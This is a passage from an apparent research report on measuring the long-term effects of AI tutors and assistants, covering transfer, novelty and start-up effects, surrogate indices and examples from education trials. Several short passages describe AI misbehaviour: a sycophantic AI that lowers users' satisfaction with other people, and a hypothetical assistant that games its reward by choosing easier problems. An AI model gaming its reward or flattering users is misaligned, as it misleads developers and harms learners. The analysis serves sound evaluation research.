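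Ninety-one pupils, chosen at random, got a written hint about their likely misunderstanding. The other 74 got a tutor by text chat. Before each session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the pupil saw it. The pupil's screen looked the same either way.

| Success after receiving help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervising tutor |
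|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The platform had not yet taught the topic of the next unit, so success there required some transfer. Human tutors' lead over written hints fell from about 26 percentage points on the second try at the same question to 4.5 points on the next unit, and LearnLM's lead fell from about 28 points to 10. An evaluation that stopped at the second try would have overstated the value of both kinds of tutoring, because pupils can often answer a question they have just discussed with a tutor even if they can't answer the next one.

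LearnLM and human tutors were almost equal on the early measures, and LearnLM led by 5.5 points only on the new topic. The 95% interval for this lead runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so it includes zero. Using a Bayesian analysis, the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutors by any amount, however small. They estimated a probability of more than 99.9% that it was better than the written hints.

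LearnLM's questions may explain this. Its instructions were to help pupils find their own mistakes, and all five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned that it tended to ask questions rather than give answers. This may have made pupils do more of the reasoning themselves, which may have helped them apply it to the next topic. The trial did not vary the style of questioning, so this explanation is a guess.

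Its results apply to a model under close supervision. Tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with a tiny change, such as deleting an emoji. When they did edit a draft, the most common reason was pace, as LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Without supervision, some of those pupils might have given up. Factual errors would have been a smaller problem, since the team found only five in 3,617 drafts.

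The researchers call the trial exploratory, and its design limits what it can show about long-term benefit. The same pupil could have LearnLM in one session and a human tutor in the next, so the results can't show the effect of a term with either. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of explaining things from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured gap between the two would be smaller than the real one. The next unit builds directly on the last one and uses the same format, so applying earlier learning to it is near transfer on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, and may involve little delay. The researchers recommend that future trials give each pupil one kind of support for several months and then use outside, standardised tests.

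### Effects outside the conversation

Researchers studying a maths platform can use its syllabus to decide what counts as a new topic. A general assistant has no syllabus, and in one evening Ines might ask it about regression, a rash and a quarrel with her flatmate. For a general assistant, the most useful definition of far transfer is an effect on parts of a user's life that the conversation was not about and that the developer did not tune the system for.

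Such effects can be good or bad, and a test of statistics would not measure them. Ines might get into the habit of asking how a study chose its patients, and start asking this in ward meetings. Or she might get so much help from the AI in the evenings that she stops going to her study group, and loses friends as well as the explanations they gave her. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people talked to a sycophantic AI about their own decisions and became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. A later section covers experiments on whether giving up AI changes how much time people spend with others.

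Training an assistant to improve a distant outcome can turn that outcome into a near one. If a company rewards its assistant for users' scores on a weekly statistics quiz, the assistant may learn to teach what is on the quiz. A higher score is then as weak a sign of learning statistics in general as a gain on a researcher's own test is of learning mathematics. The company could learn more from an outcome kept out of training, such as how well users handle a real data set in a different course.

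Researchers can't measure every part of a person's life, and if they try, some differences will appear by chance. Distant effects, such as changes in students' friendships, are also likely to be small, and detecting an effect a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many people. So a trial with a few hundred students that finds no change in their friendships shows very little. Luettgau and colleagues could say more about wellbeing because they had over 2,000 participants and a narrow interval around their estimate. A practical trial for Ines's university might use an unassisted statistics test in May as its main outcome, and add a test in a related course and a question about how often students still see their study group.

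## How effects change as people get used to a system

A test in May would measure how the assistant had affected students at Ines's university over most of a year. Most studies of AI assistants stop much sooner, while users are still beginners. The effect in the second week can differ from the effect in the twentieth, even if nobody forgets anything, because people use a system differently once they know it.

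### Novelty, start-up cost, habit and survivorship

A novelty effect is a change in use or outcome that is caused by a system being new and fades as people get used to it. In September, Ines might study an extra half hour each evening because the assistant is fun to try, and so do better on her first quiz. By November she may be back to her usual hours. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) cites research in which activity trackers and smart speakers lost their appeal once the novelty wore off, while some game-like learning systems stayed appealing.

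People need time and effort to learn to use a system well, which makes early results look worse than later ones. Ines may waste two weeks pasting in data that the assistant misreads, or take a month to learn that asking for a hint helps her more than asking for the answer. In a school, much of this time and effort comes from teachers.

Habit can keep people using a system whether or not it benefits them, and it may affect ratings too. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on the five-point scale than people who had switched from a competitor. The researchers attribute the gap to habit and defaults, though people who switch products may just be harder to please.

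When disappointed users leave, the average rating among those who remain goes up, an effect called survivorship. Say 60 of 100 users rate an assistant 4 and the other 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If 30 of the dissatisfied users quit and nobody else changes their rating, the average rises to 3.7, which a company could mistake for growing appreciation.

### Computers in the classroom, 1983

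Early research on computers in schools seemed to show a novelty effect. In 1983 James Kulik and two colleagues combined 51 evaluations of computer-based teaching in grades 6 to 12. The average advantage over conventional teaching was 0.56 SD in studies of up to four weeks, 0.30 SD in studies of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 SD in longer ones.

The education researcher Richard Clark used these figures in a review published the same year, arguing that the medium of instruction makes no difference to learning. He thought students paid more attention and tried harder when the medium was unfamiliar, and that the extra effort wore off.

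Clark may well have been right, but the three averages come from different studies. Short experiments are easier to control, and they probably relied more on narrow tests closely matched to the lesson, which tend to show larger effects. Researchers would have to follow the same classes over time to establish that an effect fades.

### The Cognitive Tutor Algebra trial

The best-known trial to follow a tutoring system into a second year found the opposite pattern. From 2007 to 2010, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I in nearly 150 middle and high schools in seven states. Students spent about three days a week on textbook and group work and the other two using an intelligent tutoring system. The researchers paired similar schools and randomly chose one from each pair to get the course, while the other kept its existing algebra lessons.

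Teachers had three days of training before the school year and one day during it. RAND and the publisher gave schools only the support an ordinary customer would get. Each school took part for two years with new students each year, so the students were beginners both times. In the second year, only the schools and any teachers who stayed had a year's experience.

John Pane and colleagues published the results in 2014. In the first year, the effect was close to zero in middle schools and slightly negative in high schools, and neither result was statistically significant. In the second year, the estimate was about 0.2 standard deviations in both, but only the high-school result was significant. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, the middle schools may have had too few students to confirm a similar effect. However,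 the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that checks education research, lists the second-year gain as not significant in its *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026).

To show that an effect grew from one year to the next, researchers have to test the difference between the years. A significant result in only one of them isn't enough. Sales, Prihar and colleagues tested this difference in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, using students' answers to each of the 32 exam questions. For a high-school student with a 50% chance of getting a question right, the course lowered that chance by about 2.5 percentage points in the first year and raised it by about 3 in the second. Neither year's average effect was significant, but the change between years was (p < 0.001).

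In high schools, the estimated effect improved from the first year to the second on all 32 questions. Students taking the course did clearly worse on some questions about rearranging algebraic expressions in the first year, but this gap disappeared in the second. The p-value may be too small, because the statistical model did not account for a whole school having a good or bad year. In middle schools, the estimated average effect from the same analysis was near zero in both years.

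### Why the second year went better

Teachers' experience with the software may explain this, but a drop in students' use complicates that explanation. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) examined software records for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that got the course. The median student spent 33.5 hours on the software in the first year and 23.8 in the second, and the number of problems fell from 309 to 228.

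Schools also departed further from the publisher's design. Some, especially in Texas, asked for customised versions that changed the order of topics, usually to suit state standards or test dates. Teachers could move a student on before the software judged that she had mastered a section. They did this in about 1% of sections in the first year and 2% in the second, and in Texas the share rose from 3% to 14%.

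Israni and colleagues raise the possibility that schools learned to use the software less but for the right topics and students. That would be a start-up problem, since schools needed a year to find out what suited them. Moving students on early is unlikely to have helped, because the researchers estimate that it probably lowered scores.

The gain could also have come from the textbook and group work, which the software did not record. The publisher released new versions of the software during the trial, so the second-year students did not use quite the same product. RAND randomised which schools got the course but not how experienced their teachers were, so the trial can't show whether teachers' experience caused the gain.

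An earlier federal experiment came closer to isolating the effect of experience. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) reports on 428 volunteer teachers who were randomly assigned within their schools to use a software product or not. After one year, test scores showed no significant effect in any grade, although about nine in ten teachers said they would use the products again. The researchers then compared the software's effect in the first and second years for 115 teachers who continued for a second year with new students.

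| Software | Change in effect in second year | Hours per student, first year | Hours per student, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, first grade | Not significant | 43 | 20 |
| Reading, fourth grade | Not significant | 12 | 16 |
| Maths, sixth grade | Significantly worse | 14 | 11 |
| Algebra | Significantly better | 22 | 24 |

Education Week (2009) reported that the two algebra products, one of which was Cognitive Tutor, led to gains of similar size, but only among students whose teachers had used them for two years in a row. Together with RAND's result, this makes an initial adjustment period the most likely explanation for algebra. That explanation doesn't generalize well, since a second year had no measurable effect on reading and made the sixth-grade result worse. Changes in hours of use didn't explain the pattern either.

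The 115 teachers were only 27% of those who began. Campuzano and colleagues compared the same teachers in both years, so attrition alone could not have produced the changes, but the teachers who left might have fared differently. They may not have left out of disappointment, because the study dropped some products and classrooms to save money, and some teachers changed schools or grades.

### Errors in either direction

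A four-week study of classroom computers in the early 1980s would probably have promised too much, and a one-year study of Cognitive Tutor would have missed the gain in high schools. As a rough formula,

effect now = lasting effect + novelty effect − start-up cost.

Suppose Ines's university is choosing between two assistants. The first gives lively worked answers. Its lasting effect is 0.10 SD, and novelty adds 0.20 SD in the first week. The second makes students attempt each problem first. Its lasting effect is 0.25 SD, but students find it awkward, which reduces the effect by 0.30 SD in the first week. A one-week trial would measure an effect of 0.30 SD for the first assistant and −0.05 SD for the second. By spring the effects would be 0.10 SD and 0.25 SD, so if the university had relied on the trial, it would have bought the less effective assistant.

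Running the trial for a second week might not reveal the mistake. If the boost from novelty and the loss from the initial difficulty of learning the system are about equal and fade at the same rate, the measured effect stays level while students' behaviour changes a good deal.

### Five days of advice from a chatbot

In a Google DeepMind trial, the change over time was larger than the difference between versions of the AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had people discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned participants to an AI that knew nothing about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

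The 992 people in the analysis noticed the personalisation, but it barely affected how close they felt to the AI. Average closeness over the five-day trial was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire profile. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 from the first session to the last, at much the same rate in all three groups. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose almost as fast.

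A one-session trial would have been misleading about how readily people take a personalised AI's advice. After the first conversation, people with the questionnaire-based version were 0.39 points less inclined to follow its advice than those with the plain version. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, so by the fifth day it was roughly half as large. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first resent an AI that seems to know them. But the memory group also started 0.34 points below the plain group, before its AI had any memories to draw on. The researchers note that both personalised versions had different instructions from the plain version from the first session, which may be a better explanation.

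The team attributes the rising ratings to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had five sessions, so random assignment supports the conclusion about personalisation but not this one. The topic also changed each day, from the ingredients of a good relationship to matters such as personal boundaries, and the later topics may have made people feel closer to the AI. It is less likely that people simply gave higher ratings on everything over time, because their ratings of the replies' appropriateness stayed flat.

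Survivorship can't explain the rise, because the analysis follows the same people through all five days. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished the trial, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial still provides little evidence about how the people who dropped out would have felt by Friday.

Warmer feelings towards the AI are not a benefit in themselves. By the end of the study, participants found it more acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot and to seek friendship from one. People who used the plain or memory version also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those who used the questionnaire-based version did not. The study had no comparison group without AI, so we can't tell whether the conversations caused that drop.

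### Usefulness after the first few sessions

Long and colleagues followed 12 people with technical backgrounds for three weeks as they used a writing tool based on a language model. Participants wrote opening tweets meant to interest the general public in technical topics. The tool led them through seven steps, such as picking an everyday example and turning it into an anecdote, and let them edit the instructions to the model at each step. An earlier study found that the original version reduced mental effort, but that study covered only a single hour-long session.

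Each person wrote ten openings. They took an average of 4.27 sessions to become familiar with the tool, and afterwards rated it 12.1% more useful. Most of the increase seems to have come from editing the instructions. The rated usefulness of that feature rose by 11.4%, while ratings of the other features did not change. This is consistent with users needing to learn what the tool would produce before they could steer it.

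The researchers conclude that the tool's usefulness was not just a novelty effect. Some of the novelty may still have worn off, but what users gained from practice outweighed any such loss. The study had only twelve participants and no comparison group. Users may have become better at writing such tweets themselves and credited the tool. To check this, an outside judge could have compared tweets they wrote with and without the tool in the first and third weeks.

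### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers can start by measuring both groups repeatedly and plotting the difference between them each week. A shrinking difference is consistent with novelty wearing off, and a growing one is consistent with users needing time to learn the system. Researchers should also plot each group's scores, because the difference can shrink if the comparison group catches up.

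Plotting the effect week by week takes more participants than one might expect. With 200 students in each group, the effect in any one week has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 SD on either side. Changes between weeks can be estimated more precisely because the same students take every test. If their scores in two weeks correlate at 0.7, the interval for the change in the effect is about 0.15 SD on either side. Even so, a fall from 0.25 to 0.10 SD would just miss statistical significance.

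When a company tests a new version of an existing product in a trial, it can estimate the effect separately for new and established users. Only established users notice the change, because the product is new to the others whichever version they get. If the new version raises established users' scores on unassisted problems by 6 points in the first week and 1 point in the eighth, but raises new users' scores by 1 point both times, the extra 5 points in the first week were probably due to novelty. If the new version lowers only established users' scores at first, they are probably having to relearn the product.

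This works only if the company compares the same kind of user across versions. Comparing established users directly with new ones would reintroduce survivorship bias, because people who disliked the product have already left.

Staggered start dates help separate the effect of time spent with the assistant from the effect of the time of year. In an ordinary trial, the tenth week with the assistant is also the tenth week of term, when exams are close and everyone works harder. Ines's university could randomly choose a third of the students to start in September, a third in October and a third in November. Just before the November group starts, the September group has had the assistant for about eight weeks and the October group for about four, and both can be compared with the November group. If both earlier groups showed the same benefit after their first four weeks, the time of year probably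 matters little. But once the last group starts, there are no students without the assistant left to compare against.

To detect survivorship, researchers can check how the remaining users rated the product in their first week. In the example of the 100 users, those who stayed had given an average rating of 3.7 from the start. Continuing to test people who stop using the system is even better, because dropout can also distort a trial's main result (a later section covers the statistics). To detect habit, researchers need to measure an outcome other than use. If Ines opens the assistant as often in March as in October but has lost her advantage on unassisted tests, her use doesn't show that she is still benefiting.

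### When the model changes during the study

An AI assistant's developer may replace the model several times during a nine-month trial, a problem the algebra software had only in a mild form. A three-week study in April 2025 could have included the few days when GPT-4o was most flattering. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison between students with and without the assistant on any given date. But when the benefit grows from one month to the next, researchers can't tell whether the students or the model improved.

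The simplest remedy is to freeze the model version so that every participant uses the same one until the end of the study. This makes the results easier to interpret, but by then the developer may no longer offer that model, and some participants may have moved to a newer one on their own accounts.

Researchers can instead accept updates, record which version wrote each reply, and randomise who gets the update first. Half the assistant group could switch in January while the other half, the holdback, keeps the old version until March. Suppose the assistant's benefit was 0.10 SD before the switch and by March is 0.22 SD with the new version and 0.16 SD with the old. The update then accounts for 0.06 SD of the increase. The other 0.06 SD came from something that affected both halves, such as growing skill or the time of year. Researchers should not measure in the first week after the switch,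 because an update can cause its own novelty effect and its own temporary difficulties as people adjust.

An assistant that remembers its users keeps changing even when researchers freeze its version. In the DeepMind trial, the memory group's AI received a longer summary each day, and the number of personal details people shared rose faster in that group than in the group without personalisation. Including a group whose assistant has no memory, as that trial did, lets researchers separate the effects of the assistant's memory from those of users learning about the assistant.

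The comparison group can change as well. Campuzano and colleagues did not know whether teachers without the study's software had started using other products in the second year. Students without the university's assistant can use a free chatbot, which may improve a great deal between September and May. The university could ask these students each month which AI tools they have used and for what, so that it knows what it is comparing its assistant with.

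## When a short-term measure can stand for a long-term outcome

A trial that runs from September to May might test a model that its developer replaces in January. Developers therefore want proxies, which they can measure early and use in place of the outcome they care about. A surrogate is a proxy that researchers have shown to predict how a treatment will change the later outcome. This is a stricter test than predicting the outcome itself, and most proxies in common use have never passed it.

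Tutoring software records how long students work, how many problems they complete, which skills it counts as mastered and how much they like it, but all four measures can mislead. High-school students in the Cognitive Tutor Algebra trial used the software less in the year when it seemed to work better. On ALEKS, however, a drop in study time came with worse results on supervised tests. Hints can inflate a mastery score, and students can prefer lessons that teach them less.

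AI companies have similar measures, such as minutes of use, return visits, completed tasks and the time users say they have saved. But more activity can be a sign that a product is serving its users badly. Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately showed some users worse results. They refined their queries more to finish the same tasks, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The example comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

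Minutes of use can also mean different things for different people. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. (A later section covers minutes and wellbeing among Claude users.) Task completion can be ambiguous too, though it looks more reliable. Ferreira and colleagues found that Alexa users who started a recipe or repair got through half the steps on average. A cook who stops at step five may have given up or may already know the rest.

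### Programmers who thought they were faster

Researchers can easily ask users how much time an AI system saves them, but users find this hard to judge. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared programmers' estimates with recorded times. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

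The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR estimated that tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and took the newcomers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

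People may be able to tell which tasks AI will speed up most, even when they are far off about how much time it will save. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, because people use AI to build extras, such as an interactive dashboard, that they would not otherwise have thought worth building. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew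 about the first trial.

For a more direct measurement, researchers can give everyone the same task and compare the results. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study compared two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

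Even an accurate figure for time saved is only a proxy for what an employer wants. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that AI tools made coding more productive without a matching rise in software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues took longer to check changes and sent more of them back.

### Heart drugs that fixed the measurement

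Medicine has a famous case of a proxy that improved while the outcome it stood for got worse. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and in the 1970s and 1980s doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors prescribed the drugs widely, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths among heart attack survivors. Its researchers first gave the drugs to survivors and kept only the patients whose extra beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos (3.5%). The drugs reduced the extra beats but could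 also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

Extra heartbeats did correlate with death, but the correlation gave the wrong prediction about the drugs. This can happen when the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, as in CAST, or when something else causes both the proxy and the outcome. For example, cheerful people might give an assistant higher ratings and also feel better six months later. Ratings would then predict wellbeing even if the quality of the conversations had no effect on it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden common cause leads companies to overestimate long-term effects, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

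In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that excludes both problems. Let W be the treatment a person gets, S the early measure, Y the later outcome, and X what researchers knew about the person beforehand. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write the criterion as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

which means that W and Y are independent given S and X. In other words, once researchers know someone's early measure and background, learning which treatment the person got does not help them predict the later outcome. CAST's drugs failed this test because patients taking them faced a higher risk of death than their heart rhythm suggested.

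### A prediction of +0.10 and a true effect of −0.10

Suppose a company makes its assistant warmer, and in a two-week test the change raises ratings by 0.5 SD. Past records show that each additional SD of rating goes with 0.2 SD more wellbeing six months later. The company predicts a gain of

0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10 SD.

But the warmer version also keeps people chatting on evenings when they would have seen friends, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.2 SD. Even if the whole link between ratings and wellbeing is causal, the true effect is

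0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.10 SD.

If half of that link exists only because generally cheerful people score higher on both measures, the effect is worse, at 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.15 SD. Testing the change on ten million users would not help, because it would only make the estimate of +0.10 more precise.

In the first scenario, the rating fails Prentice's criterion, which requires that the version not predict the outcome after accounting for the rating. If a group using the old version and a group using the new one give the same average rating, the group using the new version will still end up 0.2 SD lower in wellbeing.

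### How the surrogate index works

A single early measure will rarely satisfy the criterion. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into one prediction, the surrogate index. The method needs two sets of data. One is a short experiment that records who got the treatment and their early measures, but ends before the long-term outcome. The other covers people whose early measures and long-term outcomes are both known, although nobody needs to know what treatment they had. The calculation has three steps:

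1. In the second data set, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures and background. Its prediction for someone with early measures s and background x is the index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Use the model to calculate an index for every person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the comparison group's average index from the treatment group's.

With random assignment, the estimate is

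effect = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0].

If the model is a weighted sum, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding the results.

The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that nothing unmeasured influenced who got the treatment, which random assignment guarantees. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion, requires that among people with the same early measures, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on whether they got the treatment. Comparability requires that people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both data sets.

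For the warmer assistant, an index based only on ratings gives 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 SD, the same wrong answer as before. The company assigned the versions at random, so unconfoundedness holds. Surrogacy fails because of the lost evenings with friends. (Comparability fails slightly too, since the past users all had the old version, but nearly all of the error comes from surrogacy.)

The company could repair the index by measuring what it missed. Suppose the new version reduces time with friends by 0.4 SD. Among past users with equal ratings, each SD of time with friends goes with 0.5 SD more wellbeing, and the weight on ratings is still 0.2. The index then gives

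0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.10 SD,

which is correct. To include that measure, though, somebody had to suspect that friendships mattered. The two data sets could not have revealed the omission, because neither of them records both the version a person used and that person's later wellbeing. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with a hidden common cause, at the price of further assumptions.

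### Nine years of job training predicted from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tried the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had already followed people for nine years. In Riverside County, which had assigned people at random, training raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. The team set these long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the early quarters. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to later employment.

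| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, a prediction that the effect so far would continue would have been almost twice the true benefit, while the index was nearly right. With only one quarter, the index was much further off than the simple average.

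Athey and colleagues could also use the full records to test the assumptions. They found no clear violation of surrogacy by the sixth quarter, but comparability failed its test even though the estimate was close. The task was also a little easier than it sounds, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average. The researchers know that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of results. They propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies of similar programmes don't have to wait for long-term results of their own.

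### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked a surrogate index against 200 completed Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 test groups. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days. The index and the full 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

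That figure makes the index look better than it is, because most changes had no significant effect, and an index can easily match the two-month results on those. Of every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results, it would have launched 65 based on the two-week index. It would also have launched about 17 that the two-month results did not support, though none that they showed to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests, if each lasted two weeks, to make up for the missed improvements. They argue that shorter tests would probably leave room for the extra ones.

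This is a good result for Netflix's purposes, but it falls well short of what Ines's university needs. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index was partly predicting data it already contained. The outcome also measured product use, and predicting viewing correctly can't show whether viewers are better off.

The platform experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions they listed include changes to the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and low-quality sites. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Making an assistant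 more flattering, or quicker to hand over answers, is also a change to the quality of content, so AI developers should probably expect more reversals than Netflix found.

### How Google measured what users learn from adverts

Showing more search adverts raises Google's revenue immediately, but people who see poor adverts may learn to ignore all of them. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described in 2015 how the company measured this learning. It randomly assigned users to two groups, which saw different adverts for weeks, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

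To track the learning during a test, the team compared people who saw the new adverts every day with people randomly chosen to see them for that day only. Both groups saw the same pages that day, but only the first had seen the new adverts before. The gap between the groups grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. The researchers used the results to build a model that predicts long-term clicking from short-term measures, and Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

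Such a curve also shows how much a short test would miss. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues, changes to content ranking can take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on how many people use the platform each day. If the effect follows

effect after t days = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30)),

a one-week test captures 15% of it and a two-week test 28%. A company could multiply the early estimate to compensate, provided it has good reason to expect this curve. At Pinterest, the effect of adding notification badges shrank from 7% to 2.5% over time, so multiplying the early figure would have made the error worse.

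An AI developer could use Google's approach by giving two groups of users different versions of its system for two months, then giving both groups the same version for a week. Differences between the groups in that last week, such as how often people attempt a problem before asking, would reflect habits formed during the two months.

### Why a surrogate can fail after training

Researchers establish a surrogate by studying past changes. Training an assistant to raise that surrogate may raise it in ways those changes did not, and it may then no longer predict the long-term outcome. One participant in the platform workshop described a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, but day-60 activity might not change. In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases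 as long as adverts are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product.

Suppose Ines's assistant ends each session with one problem that the student solves alone. In past trials by the company that makes it, versions that raised the success rate on that problem by 10 percentage points also raised exam scores in May by 4 points. The company starts rewarding the assistant when students solve the last problem, and the success rate climbs from 60% to 80%. At the ratio seen in the trials, May exam scores should rise by 8 points. But if the assistant chooses the problem, training will favour easier ones. If 15 of the 20 percentage points come from easier problems and only 5 from better teaching, exam scores will rise by 2 points.

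Prentice's criterion held for the earlier versions but fails for the new one, because a student who solves the last problem with the new version probably knows less than one who solved it with an earlier version. This loophole would close if somebody else chose the problems, though training might produce another, such as the system working through a very similar problem with the student just beforehand. Using a surrogate to choose between two finished versions is less risky than training on it, because neither version has been adjusted thousands of times to score well on it.

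*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives some evidence from business by comparing ways of choosing which customers get an offer. Choosing them to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, whereas choosing them with a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did better. That index had been fitted to the long-term outcome, but nobody had yet spent years optimising against it.

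### Checking a surrogate

A developer that wants to rely on a surrogate needs completed long trials to compare it with. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for them, and that even a few are valuable for checking an index, although building one from experiments alone takes at least as many trials as the index has components. A workable procedure would be:

1. Collect finished trials of similar changes with similar users, each with both the early measures and the long-term outcome. Include changes that did harm. Companies tend to stop bad tests early, so harmful changes are scarce among long trials.
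2. Write down the formula for the surrogate, then predict each trial's long-term effect from its early data. Leave that trial out when fitting the formula.
3. Compare the predictions with the results, looking at the size of the errors as well as the sign. Also check whether the version people used still predicts their outcome after accounting for the early measures.
4. Repeat the check with a new long trial whenever training changes in a way that could affect the surrogate, above all when the surrogate or something close to it becomes part of the reward.

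Chance can make a useless surrogate look good in the second step. If one group in a trial happens to contain more cheerful people, it will have both higher ratings and higher wellbeing, even when the two versions are identical. Across many trials, this produces a correlation between the estimated early and long-term effects that the versions did not cause. To avoid this, researchers can randomly split each trial's participants in half, then estimate the early effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other.

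The results of the third step give a more realistic margin of error than the index's own confidence interval, which assumes that surrogacy and comparability hold. Suppose the prediction errors in past trials had an SD of 0.06, in units of the outcome's SD. A predicted gain of 0.08 SD then has a 95% range of roughly −0.04 to 0.20, so the company can't be confident that the new version helps. A small library of trials also leaves much doubt about how often the surrogate gets the direction of an effect right. Even if it did so in all of 12 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%.

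The fourth step is the hardest to fit into a company's schedule. A six-month trial takes too long for a model that changes every few weeks, let alone every five hours. The company could run new long trials only when it changes the reward, and keep a small group of users on the previous version each time. Until the six-month results arrive, it could compare the two groups' outcomes after one month and three, and stop using the surrogate if the new version falls well short of the prediction.

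## Trials that assign people an AI system or a version of it

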